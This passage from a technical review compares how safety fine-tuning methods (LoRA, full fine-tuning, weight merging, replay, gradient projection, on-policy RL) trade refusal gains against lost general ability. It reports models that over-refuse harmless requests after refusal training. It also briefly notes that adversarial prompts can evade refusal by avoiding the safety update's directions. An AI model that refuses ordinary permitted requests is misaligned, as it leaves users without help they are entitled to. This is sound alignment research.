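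The table shows the programming results for Llama. The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ columns show the percentage of programs that passed, and the last column shows the rise in loss on the Wikipedia text, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71 | 50.79 | 0 |
| LoRA | 36.99 | 54.76 | 10.73 |
| DoRA | 37.80 | 56.08 | 13.51 |
| HRA | 35.57 | 55.64 | 15.09 |
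| MiLoRA | 37.80 | 54.06 | 22.61 |
| OFT | 39.02 | 54.41 | 25.01 |
| PiSSA | 40.45 | 53.88 | 43.00 |

OFT forgot more than twice as much as LoRA here, the reverse of the ranking in *PEFT-Arena*. But LoRA's low forgetting may partly reflect weaker learning, because the adapters that forgot more, apart from HRA, also scored as high or higher on HumanEval+. The differences on HumanEval+ are only a few of its 164 problems, though, and MBPP+ does not show the same pattern, since PiSSA forgot most and scored lowest on it.

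All of this forgetting was slight. LoRA's rise in loss means the model gave each word fragment of Wikipedia about 1% less probability on average, and PiSSA's means about 4% less. Loss on Wikipedia is a poor measure of whether a model can still follow instructions, which *PEFT-Arena* tested directly. The two studies disagree about the best adapter partly because they measured different abilities and partly because they chose learning rates differently.

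LoRA did not always forget least. With the smallest adapters on Qwen in mathematics, tuning selected a high learning rate for LoRA, and LoRA forgot more than any other method. With the largest adapters on Llama, OFT forgot least. Li and colleagues did not train a fully fine-tuned model for comparison, so their results favour LoRA over other adapters but do not show that freezing beats full fine-tuning.

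They also checked how often published comparisons use the same precautions. They reviewed papers behind the methods in a widely used software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and found 64 that compared trained methods. Nearly all documented that the methods shared a starting model and training data in at least one main comparison. Only 25 established all the relevant conditions together, including which matrices the methods adapted and how many parameters they trained. Nine reported training both the new method and its main rival more than once, and gave the resulting uncertainty. Seven showed that the researchers had chosen each method's learning rate from at least three candidates, using separate validation data.

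Most of the other papers were unclear about these precautions, so the audit doesn't show that their experiments lacked them. But readers can't rule out that the new method did better because it was better tuned. The audited papers introduce adapters rather than study alignment, but the LoRA baseline in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' safety experiments raises a similar doubt.

### From code and mathematics to alignment data

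Biderman and colleagues' experiment on chat data is closer to alignment training than their work on code. They trained Llama-2-7B on Tülu-v2-mix, a dataset of about 326,000 examples that include conversations, reasoning and programming. The table shows retention on their usual three tests.

| Method | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.7 |
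| LoRA, rank 256 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.0 | 65.2 | 62.1 |

After two epochs, the fully fine-tuned model had the best retention. It also scored higher than all three LoRA models on MT-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K, although the MT-Bench differences were within the margin of error. A developer who stopped training at that point would have had no reason to freeze the weights. LoRA's advantage appeared only with longer training, which hardly improved the fully fine-tuned model's chat quality any further.

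Refusal training can do much more damage than this, even with far fewer examples. Training on one thousand identical refusals lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning score by about 31 points. LoRA may help most where full fine-tuning does the most damage, as it did on code. That would explain why its advantage was large in some safety experiments and small on varied chat data. The evidence for this pattern comes from only a few datasets, and *PEFT-Arena* reports an exception in which full fine-tuning greatly damaged Llama's general ability and LoRA did no better on mathematics.

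The exception resembles LoRA's poor results on Xue and Mirzasoleiman's small chat model and in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' safety experiments. All three experiments started from a chat model and included instruction following in their tests of general ability. Biderman and colleagues started from a pre-trained model and used multiple-choice tests, which would not have detected a loss of instruction following.

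Matching models on how much they have learned is also harder in alignment than in programming, because a model can refuse too much but can't become too good at passing HumanEval. Researchers who compare retention at equal safety therefore also have to match the models on over-refusal.

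## What measurements of the weights show

Researchers can test the low-rank explanation by comparing a model's weights before and after training. These comparisons are good evidence that full fine-tuning changes more directions than refusal training needs. They are weaker evidence that the extra changes damage other abilities, because most of the measurements are correlational and don't show which change did the damage. Interventions, in which researchers edit the trained weights and retest the model, are better evidence of cause.

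### Singular values and stable rank

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a list of entries. Each entry has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. For each entry, the matrix in effect multiplies how far the input points along the input direction by the strength, then adds that much of the output direction to the result. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the list runs from the strongest entry to the weakest. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the adapter's list has a single entry, with input direction a, output direction b and strength s.

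To study an update, researchers subtract the old matrix from the new one and decompose the difference, ΔW, into directions, each with a strength. The size of the update is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. Stable rank, the intrinsic dimension in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. It measures how widely the update spreads over its directions.

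Suppose an update has strengths of 6, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Its ordinary rank is 6. The squares add up to 60 and the largest is 36, so its stable rank is 60/36, or about 1.7. Another common measure counts how many of the largest strengths are needed to reach 90% of the sum of squares, which here is 3. The same update can therefore have a rank of 6, 3 or about 1.7 depending on the measure, so results from papers that use different measures aren't directly comparable.

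### How many directions an update uses

Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals and calculated the stable rank of the change in each matrix. In most layers, it was about 40 to 100. Rank-1 adapters, whose change to each matrix has a stable rank of exactly 1, made the same model about as safe. Full fine-tuning therefore changed far more directions than the refusals required.

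Those values are high only compared with an adapter's. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about 1,000, so the safety updates were much more concentrated than noise. A few strong directions on top of many weak ones would give this result. The low-rank explanation is right only if the strong directions produce the refusals and the weak ones cause the harm, and stable rank can't show whether they do.

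Biderman and colleagues applied the 90% measure to Llama-2-7B during full fine-tuning on raw Python code. After 250 million tokens, the weight updates already needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has, and the number grew with more training. Updates to the MLPs needed more directions than updates to the attention matrices, and the middle layers needed more than the first and last layers.

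Much of that spread may have no function. In one attention matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined, about 2,000 of the 4,096 directions made up 90% of the original weights, and the update had a similar spread. They note that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces much the same pattern. They also caution that a task may need fewer directions than it takes to reproduce the full fine-tuning update. Their analysis covered only continued pre-training, and training on a thousand refusals might give a quite different result.

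Evidence from activations, as well as from rank-1 adapters, suggests that refusal needs few directions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely disables refusal, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. A rank-1 update could plausibly trigger refusal in the same way. But determining which requests to refuse is more complex than triggering refusal, and may take more directions.

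*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies the finding. It calculates a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's ability or too vague. The directions differed, although the safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them to the activations produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A small change may therefore be enough to make a model refuse, but it can also cause over-refusal. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that LoRA left reasoning scores nearly intact in several models that had begun to refuse many harmless requests.

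### Update size and the effect on harmless prompts

The size of a weight update is a poor predictor of how much general ability a model loses. The adapters that Mou and colleagues trained changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, perhaps because of their higher learning rate, but they preserved ability better.

Full fine-tuning on its own shows the same mismatch between how much the weights change and how much ability the model loses. Adding general examples to the safety data made the updates much larger, probably in part because training took about four times as many steps. But the models trained on the mixture generally kept more ability than those trained on safety data alone. DPO changed the weights much less than SFT and did less harm in most cases, although full fine-tuning ran for one epoch with DPO and three with SFT.

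Measuring how the update changes a model's hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer) on actual prompts is more informative. Mou and colleagues ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through each model and measured how far its hidden states at the last token had moved from the starting model's. Compared with full fine-tuning, SFT with LoRA moved the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

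That pattern is desirable in safety training, and it explains how a larger change in the weights could do less damage. However, the model begins its answer from its state at the end of the prompt. The fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests, so part of their larger shift may be the start of a refusal. The measurement can't separate that from damage to the model's knowledge or reasoning.

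### The angle between the update and the original weights

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage by the direction of its updates. Split an input into x₀, which lies along the input directions of the original matrix W₀, and x₁, which lies along those of the update ΔW. The new matrix then gives

(W₀ + ΔW)(x₀ + x₁) = W₀x₀ + ΔWx₁ + (W₀x₁ + ΔWx₀)

The two terms in the last pair of brackets represent interference between the old abilities and the new behaviour. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, both terms are zero and the update does not affect the old abilities.

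To test this, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the original matrix, and found the largest cosine between any pair. A cosine of 1 means two directions are parallel, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the five matrices with the most overlap, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, an angle of more than 84 degrees, and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, an angle of less than 67 degrees.

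LoRA's low figure is close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Comparing eight directions of the update with eight of the model's main directions in every matrix of the Llama model gives about 14,000 pairs, and if the directions were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.06. The low figure therefore does not show that adapter training steered the update away from the model's main directions. Full fine-tuning is the unusual case, because it changed the weights in directions so close to the main ones.

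Eight directions are also a very small part of a matrix. If it takes about 2,000 to make up 90% of the weights, as in the Llama-2 matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined, an update can avoid the top eight and still respond to thousands of others that the model uses. The derivation requires the update to avoid every direction the model uses, which is impossible if the matrix is square and responds at least slightly to every input, because no direction is left at right angles to the rest.

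The cosine also ignores the strength of each direction, which makes it a doubtful guide to interference. When Mou and colleagues compared more directions than the adapter's rank, the largest cosine rose substantially, even though the extra directions had practically zero strength and so no effect on the output.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman took strength into account and found a smaller difference. They compared full fine-tuning of their 14-billion-parameter model with rank-4 LoRA adapters on all its main matrices. They measured how much the updates overlapped with the original weights as a whole and with the weights' 16 strongest directions, separately for inputs and outputs. LoRA's updates overlapped less in most types of matrix, though sometimes only slightly.

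Mou and colleagues compared adapters trained on safety, finance and code with one another, which avoids some of the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The safety adapter overlapped least with the original weights and did the least harm to general performance. They conclude that safety is more separate from a model's other abilities than finance or code is. The result fits their theory, but it is based on three datasets that also differ in style, length and difficulty.

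Safety training may produce such separation without an adapter. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who described safety fine-tuning as a small change to MLP weights, nearly at right angles to the original ones. The change has almost no effect on harmless inputs but moves unsafe ones sharply towards refusal. The paper adds that an adversarial prompt can avoid triggering a refusal if its activations lie outside the update's directions. On this account, part of the separation comes from what the model learns rather than from freezing its weights.

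The interventions that most directly test the overlap theory gave it little support. In experiments on reasoning models, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gained little by reducing the overlap of their safety adapters, but these used LoRA, which had little overlap to begin with. Removing the overlap from a fully fine-tuned model would be a more demanding test, because that is where, according to the theory, most of the damage occurs.

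### Intruder dimensions

An update at right angles to the model's main directions can itself cause forgetting. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed the whole weight matrices after training, not just the updates. They found new directions among the main ones after LoRA, which they named intruder dimensions, but not after full fine-tuning.

Suppose, for example, that the three strongest entries in a matrix have strengths of 10, 8 and 6, and all the others are below 1. An adapter adds an entry of strength 7, with input and output directions at right angles to those three. The strongest entries are now about 10, 8, 7 and 6, so a direction that had hardly any influence before training ranks third. Full fine-tuning can make a change of the same total size by tilting many existing directions slightly, without adding a strong new one.

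The low overlap that Mou and colleagues measured and the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found may be the same phenomenon, because a strong update nearly at right angles to the main directions would create an intruder dimension. Mou and colleagues regard that separation as protection for the old abilities, but it protects them only if ordinary inputs have little component along the new direction. A strong update will magnify whatever component they do have.

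To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strengths of those dimensions after training. Forgetting changed as a result, and they concluded that LoRA's forgetting is concentrated in those directions. They also found that LoRA forgets less overall than full fine-tuning. Still, their results show that a small number of directions can cause much of the forgetting, so keeping an update low-rank doesn't guarantee that it will prevent forgetting.

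Intruder dimensions accumulated when the researchers trained LoRA models on several tasks one after another, and those models tended to perform worse. That could matter for developers who add a safety patch each time they discover new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues' LoRA models lost little general ability over three rounds of patches, but three rounds may be too few to reveal a gradual build-up.

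### Restoring the original directions

Li and colleagues also used their comparison of adapters, which included no safety training, to test whether models remember more when their weights stay closer to the original geometry. One of their measures, hyperspherical energy, describes how the rows of a matrix are spread out in direction:

energy = sum of 1 / (distance between two rows, each scaled to length one)

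The sum covers every pair of rows. OFT's rotations are designed to preserve it, but with the largest adapters all six methods changed it by less than 0.01% on average, including methods such as LoRA that are not designed to do so.

The strengths barely changed either. In the largest Llama adapters, the change in the strengths was only 3% to 4% as large as the total change in the weights for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and about 11% for MiLoRA. Li and colleagues prove that this is roughly what to expect, because a small random update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix mostly changes its directions, and the change in the strengths is only about 1/64 (1.6%) of the total change.

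Models whose weights stayed closer to their original geometry did not reliably retain more of their general abilities. On Llama, the largest PiSSA adapter changed the angles between rows less than LoRA did, but it caused more forgetting in all three training runs. Its loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.049 for LoRA.

The researchers then edited the trained models by replacing each direction's strength with the one that held the same place in the original list. With the largest adapters, this changed task performance by less than one percentage point, so the new skills depended on the changed directions and not on the changed strengths. This is compatible with the results on intruder dimensions, because an intruder in third place would receive the original third-place strength and remain influential.

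In another edit, Li and colleagues restored the original directions for one group of entries at a time, the strongest, the middle or the weakest. The table shows the results of restoring the strongest group after training on mathematics. Accuracy is in percentage points, and forgetting is the change in loss on Wikipedia text, multiplied by 1,000, so a negative number means the edit undid some forgetting.

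| Method | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, forgetting | Llama, accuracy | Llama, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −1.0 | −3 | −27.4 | −25 |
| DoRA | −0.2 | −3 | −27.0 | −23 |
| OFT | +1.0 | −7 | −19.0 | −34 |
| MiLoRA | 0.0 | −4 | −5.8 | −49 |
| HRA | −77.6 | −3 | −11.1 | −89 |
| PiSSA | −87.3 | −11 | −71.2 | −63 |

For every method, restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting more on average than restoring either of the other groups. The image generator showed the same pattern. The size of the edit doesn't explain this, since the ordering held even when restoring the strongest group changed the weights less than restoring the others did.

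For LoRA on Qwen, the edit reversed some forgetting and lowered accuracy by about one point, so most of the change in the strongest directions had been unnecessary. On Llama, it removed about half of LoRA's forgetting but lowered accuracy by 27 points. PiSSA lost nearly all its accuracy on both models, as expected, because it trains the strongest components directly.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the edit itself. Combining old directions with new ones produces a matrix that no training run used, and restoring the middle group made LoRA's forgetting on Llama worse. Even so, the results are consistent with Mou and colleagues' conclusion that changes to a model's strongest directions are especially risky. They also show that freezing the original weights does not prevent an adapter from changing those directions.

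### Testing the effect of rank directly

The interventions on LoRA trace forgetting to particular directions, but they don't show that full fine-tuning does more damage because it changes more of those directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments with different ranks come closest to showing this, although they also changed the adapter's scaling.

A more direct test would start from a fully fine-tuned model that has become safe but lost much of its reasoning ability. Researchers would decompose its update, keep only the strongest 1, 4, 16 or 64 directions in each matrix, and measure safety and reasoning each time. If keeping a few directions preserved the refusals and restored reasoning, the discarded directions must have caused the loss. If reasoning returned only as the refusals disappeared, the same directions would be responsible for both, and the low-rank explanation would fail for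 that model.

The test would need a control, because cutting entries also makes the update smaller, and *PEFT-Arena* found that shrinking a finished update can recover general ability. The researchers could shrink the complete update until it was as safe as the truncated one, then compare the two on reasoning. They would also have to count refusals on the reasoning questions, since a model that starts answering again may never have lost the ability to reason. None of this requires further training, so it would take little more computation than running the benchmarks.

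## Other ways to preserve ability, compared with freezing

An adapter is one alternative to unrestricted full fine-tuning for a developer who wants to reduce the alignment tax. Other methods blend the old and new weights after training, penalise changes in the model's outputs, mix in old data, remove part of each update, or train the model on its own answers. Freezing is worth choosing for its effect on ability only if it works better than these methods or adds to their benefit.

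### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging, also called merging, mixes the weights θ₀ from before alignment with the weights θ from after it:

averaged weights = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

At α = 0 the result is the starting model, and at α = 1 it is the aligned model. The method needs no extra data or training, and a single training run gives a model for every value of α.

Lin and colleagues ran the broadest head-to-head test of such remedies. They took OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, tuned it on conversations and then aligned it over ten rounds. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. They compared averaging with these alternatives:

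- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalising the change in the weights, by its absolute size (L1) or its square (L2)
- distillation, which here penalised differences between the outputs of the trained and starting models
- LoRA at several ranks
- a moving average of the weights, taken during training

Every method reduced the loss of general ability but also lowered the reward. Averaging had a better trade-off frontier than nearly all the other methods on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation.

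Lin and colleagues' test of LoRA may have been unfair to the method. When they adapted only the MLPs, at ranks from 16 to 512, only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward. When they also adapted attention, rank 16 was enough. Their description of these runs gives no separate learning rate for LoRA, and their main runs used 10⁻⁵. Thinking Machines later found that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate that works best for full fine-tuning, so if the LoRA runs also used 10⁻⁵, the low-rank adapters may have been undertrained.

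Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging in terms of features, the clues in an input that a model relies on. Any one feature sometimes fails, but if two models perform similar tasks using different features, their average can draw on both sets, which are unlikely to fail together. The benefit shrinks if the models already use the same features or if the tasks are unrelated. Lin and colleagues proved this for a classifier with one layer, and reasoned that averaging should help most in a language model's lowest layers, where different tasks have the most in common.

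They tested the prediction by dividing the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaging one group at a time. Averaging only the lowest group raised both the reward and the scores on general tasks. They then gave each group its own α and chose the three values that best preserved the reward while keeping their mean fixed. This improved the frontier further. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model aligned with DPO, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The gains are small and reported without margins of error, but all three scores rose.

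Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced the alignment tax without lowering alignment. In their formula, α is the aligned model's share, so the recommended mixture would be 20% aligned model and 80% the model from before alignment training. It would be surprising if that mixture kept all the alignment, and the paper may in places use α for the earlier model's share instead, so a developer would do better to test the full range of α than to copy 0.2.

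### Penalising changes in the outputs

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model's outputs close to the starting model's. It needs no data beyond the training prompts, but the starting model has to score every answer, which takes extra computation and usually a second copy of the weights.

In a separate test with PPO, Lin and colleagues compared averaging against KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The stronger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. Penalties below 0.05 were impractical because the model would suddenly start refusing prompts or stopping mid-sentence.

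The benefit may be modest partly because the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training. Training is meant to change the model's answers to harmful prompts, and the penalty works against that change. The penalty has only an indirect effect on algebra problems that never appear in training. A developer could calculate it on algebra problems too, but would then need general data.

### Replaying old data

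Replay supplies that data directly by mixing examples of the old tasks into alignment training. PPO-ptx, the version of PPO that OpenAI used for the final InstructGPT, adds a term for pre-training text:

objective = usual RLHF objective + γ × average log-probability of pre-training text

The number γ sets how heavily the old text counts. With this term, InstructGPT's large loss on SQuADv2 disappeared.

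Replay did less well against averaging. Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA partly because its pre-training data are public. For replay, they mixed in up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation.

They suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample to cover everything the model had learned. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, and the largest replay set was four times that size, at 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pre-training (they give 0.03%, which matches a replay set of 400 million). A developer could instead choose text related to the abilities most at risk, but would first have to know which those are. Most outside researchers can't replay pre-training text, because the developers of most models don't publish it.

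General instruction data are easier to obtain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues mixed 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of rated answers, with their 10,000 safety examples. Training time rose from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes, and the amount of text grew from 4.0 million to 25.2 million tokens, because the general answers were much longer.

### Projecting the safety gradient

Sun and colleagues' own method, OGPSA, is designed to protect general abilities with far less data. The gradient of a loss lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction. OGPSA calculates one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of factual answers. It then removes the part of every safety gradient that lies along those two directions.

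For a single reference direction u of length one,

projected gradient = g − (g · u)u

where g is the safety gradient and g · u measures how much of it lies along u.

Take a model with two weights. Suppose the gradient of the general loss is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Let the safety gradient be g = (2, −4). Then

g · u = 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2

projected gradient = (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

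The table shows the effect of one step at a learning rate of 0.01. The estimated change in each loss is the step multiplied by the slope.

| Step | Change in the weights | Change in general loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (−0.02, +0.04) | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Projected | (−0.032, +0.024) | 0 | −0.16 |

The projected step keeps 80% of the progress on safety and, to this approximation, does not raise the general loss. If the safety gradient had been (2, 1), the ordinary step would have lowered the general loss by 0.10, and projection would have removed that benefit too.

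The protection covers only the abilities that the reference examples represent, and it is exact only for very small steps, because the reference gradients change as the weights change. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO.

The optimiser, AdamW, can also weaken the guarantee. It rescales the step for each weight separately, so if the code projects the gradient before AdamW rescales it, the resulting step may no longer be at right angles to the reference directions. In the example, AdamW's first step would move each weight by about 0.01 in the direction opposite to its gradient. The ordinary gradient (2, −4) and the projected gradient (3.2, −2.4) have the same signs, so their steps would be identical, and both would raise the general loss by about 0.01. Projection can still help over many steps and millions of weights.

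### Merging, general data and projection compared

Sun and colleagues tested all three methods against ordinary full fine-tuning. The last column of the table applies the straight-line correction, using StrongREJECT to measure safety. A positive number means the method kept more instruction following than the line predicts.

| Training | Remedy | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA | IFEval against the line |
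|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | None | 97.27 | 57.12 | 0.72 | 0 |
| | Merging | 77.34 | 63.96 | 1.43 | +1.9 |
| | General data | 71.38 | 58.60 | 3.54 | −5.0 |
| | Projection | 94.81 | 60.26 | 2.88 | +2.5 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | None | 99.87 | 43.25 | 0.28 | 0 |
| | Merging | 83.29 | 62.11 | 1.04 | +9.7 |
| | General data | 75.73 | 59.15 | 4.05 | +2.5 |
| | Projection | 94.48 | 57.67 | 3.28 | +11.4 |
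| Qwen, SFT | None | 90.48 | 57.30 | 0.79 | 0 |
| | Merging | 66.65 | 61.74 | 2.24 | +0.8 |
| | General data | 70.38 | 53.42 | 3.47 | −7.0 |
| | Projection | 87.37 | 63.03 | 3.61 | +5.3 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | None | 95.53 | 51.94 | 0.53 | 0 |
| | Merging | 73.44 | 60.44 | 1.62 | +3.1 |
| | General data | 73.16 | 56.93 | 3.49 | −0.5 |
| | Projection | 97.14 | 63.96 | 3.03 | +12.4 |

Projection did best by this measure in all four settings and kept most of the safety gain. Merging beat the line every time, but by less than two points after SFT alone. It helped more after SFT followed by DPO, where ordinary training had done more damage.

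Replaying general data preserved SimpleQA scores well but gave poor results on instruction following. It also made the safety training much weaker, as it had in Mou and colleagues' experiments. These runs mixed equal amounts of general and safety data, and replay might not weaken safety if a developer added more safety examples or trained for longer.

Sun and colleagues report an average gain for each method but warn against interpreting it without the individual scores, because the benchmarks are very different. The figure is the mean percentage change over ten tests, so a test with a low starting score can dominate it. After ordinary SFT, Qwen's average gain was 33.91%, and about 30 points of that came from WildChat alone, where the refusal rate on toxic requests rose from 16.0% to 64.2%. Over the other nine tests, the average gain would be about 4% for ordinary SFT and 15% for projection.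 Nearly all of that difference comes from SimpleQA, although the two models' scores on it were less than three points apart.

Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, 61% longer than ordinary SFT, although it processed only about a tenth more text. Most of the extra time therefore probably went to calculating and applying the projection. Projection also needs extra memory, because each reference direction has as many entries as the model has weights. At 16 bits per entry, two directions for an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 gigabytes.

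The choice of reference examples affected the results. In DPO on Qwen, protecting only the helpful direction left the SimpleQA score at 1.94, while protecting the factual direction as well raised it to 3.35. When the reference gradients stayed fixed throughout training, the score fell to 1.50, slightly below that of ordinary DPO. The two directions also match the kinds of ability that Sun and colleagues tested, so the method might do less for abilities that the reference examples don't cover.

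*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a different projection method, NSPO, as a baseline on four models. NSPO projects safety gradients away from the model's internal representations of general tasks. It preserved the models' general abilities, but on three of the four it left the success rate of harmful requests within 0.1 points of the starting model's. Because those three models hardly became safer, we can learn little from them about how well NSPO preserves ability during effective safety training.

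### Training only selected layers or units

A developer can also freeze most of the original weights and train the rest directly, without an adapter. This takes less memory than full fine-tuning, and the developer needs to store only the changed weights to restore the old model. Choosing which weights to train is difficult. Marchetta and colleagues reduced forgetting in small networks by protecting the most important units, but finding those units requires examples of the abilities to protect. Selective freezing therefore needs some of the same data as replay or projection.

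Researchers have also suggested that reinforcement learning changes only a small set of weights, even when none are frozen. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traced this pattern to rounding. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 in this format gives 1 again, so a small update disappears. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a 32-bit format, the models performed equally well, but the updates were no longer limited to a small set of weights. Unchanged weights after reinforcement learning are therefore poor evidence that a developer could have frozen them.

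### Learning from the model's own answers

SFT usually trains a model on answers that people or other models wrote. On-policy training uses answers that the model itself has just written, and a reward or a teacher determines which to reinforce. PPO and GRPO both work this way. GRPO, the later algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained each model separately on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. For SFT, they used only correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives the two larger models' gain on the trained task, followed by their average drop on the others. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a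 simpler algorithm than GRPO.

| Model | Training | Instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | +25.2, drop 27.8 | +11.1, drop 38.5 | +25.5, drop 36.4 |
| | REINFORCE | +17.8, drop 7.7 | +8.6, drop −0.1 | +7.5, drop −0.8 |
| | GRPO | +18.4, drop 3.4 | +14.6, drop −0.2 | +60.4, drop −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | +24.2, drop 5.6 | +9.4, drop 14.6 | +10.4, drop 29.2 |
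| | REINFORCE | +5.7, drop 2.9 | +6.4, drop −0.6 | +11.9, drop −0.1 |
| | GRPO | +17.0, drop 0.2 | +8.4, drop 0.2 | +29.2, drop −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned far more than SFT and forgot almost nothing, so weaker learning can't explain its advantage. On instruction following, SFT learned more, so the comparison is less even. The other tasks include two safety tests, so some of the drop is lost safety rather than lost ability.

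A high learning rate probably also contributed to SFT's loss of general ability. The default was 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate Mou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used to fully fine-tune models of similar size. Chen and colleagues tested a rate of 10⁻⁵ in SFT on answers that the starting model had written. This reduced forgetting, but the model scored lower on the trained task than it did at the higher rate, even after more epochs.

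They removed parts of GRPO to find out why it caused so little forgetting. Removing the KL penalty left the trade-off much the same, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison between answers, also caused little forgetting. The likely explanation is therefore that the model trains on fresh answers it generates itself.

The model doesn't have to generate new answers at every step. When the researchers had the Qwen models write new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT matched or exceeded its usual score on the trained task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers written only once, by the starting model, still caused severe forgetting. Generating answers every epoch takes less computation than generating them at every step, but more than training on a fixed dataset.

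Chen and colleagues relate the difference to the two directions of KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that forward KL averages over answers drawn from the target, while reverse KL averages over answers drawn from the model in training. SFT minimises forward KL, which penalises a model for missing any answer the target gives. RLHF minimises reverse KL, which penalises a model for giving answers the target would not.

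Chen and colleagues found that reverse KL can cause less forgetting than forward KL, depending on the model, even though a model can satisfy reverse KL by concentrating on one kind of answer and dropping the rest. They first simulated a policy as a single bell curve that starts on the old task and must move towards a new one. To gain 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new task, the policy lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. They then gave the policy two bell curves, one for each task. Forward KL still moved probability away from the old task's curve, with a loss of 0.12, while reverse KL shifted the new task's curve and left the old one largely intact. A language model has many kinds of answer, so it resembles the second case more closely, but a one-dimensional simulation offers only an intuition.

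### Does the change in outputs predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a more general rule, that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence from the starting model. They argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes these probabilities less.

On-policy training tends to keep a model close to where it started, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer A 60% of the time and two correct answers, B and C, 30% and 10% of the time. Training it only on the correct answers it writes moves it towards 75% B and 25% C, which preserves their original ratio. The KL divergence of this result from the starting model is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Training it on someone else's answers, all of them C, would also make it fully correct, but the KL divergence would be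 log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the correct answers gives the smallest KL divergence of any fully correct solution and that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent.

They first tested the rule on a small image network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. They then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each possible predictor of forgetting, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

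| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest stretching factor | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
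| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

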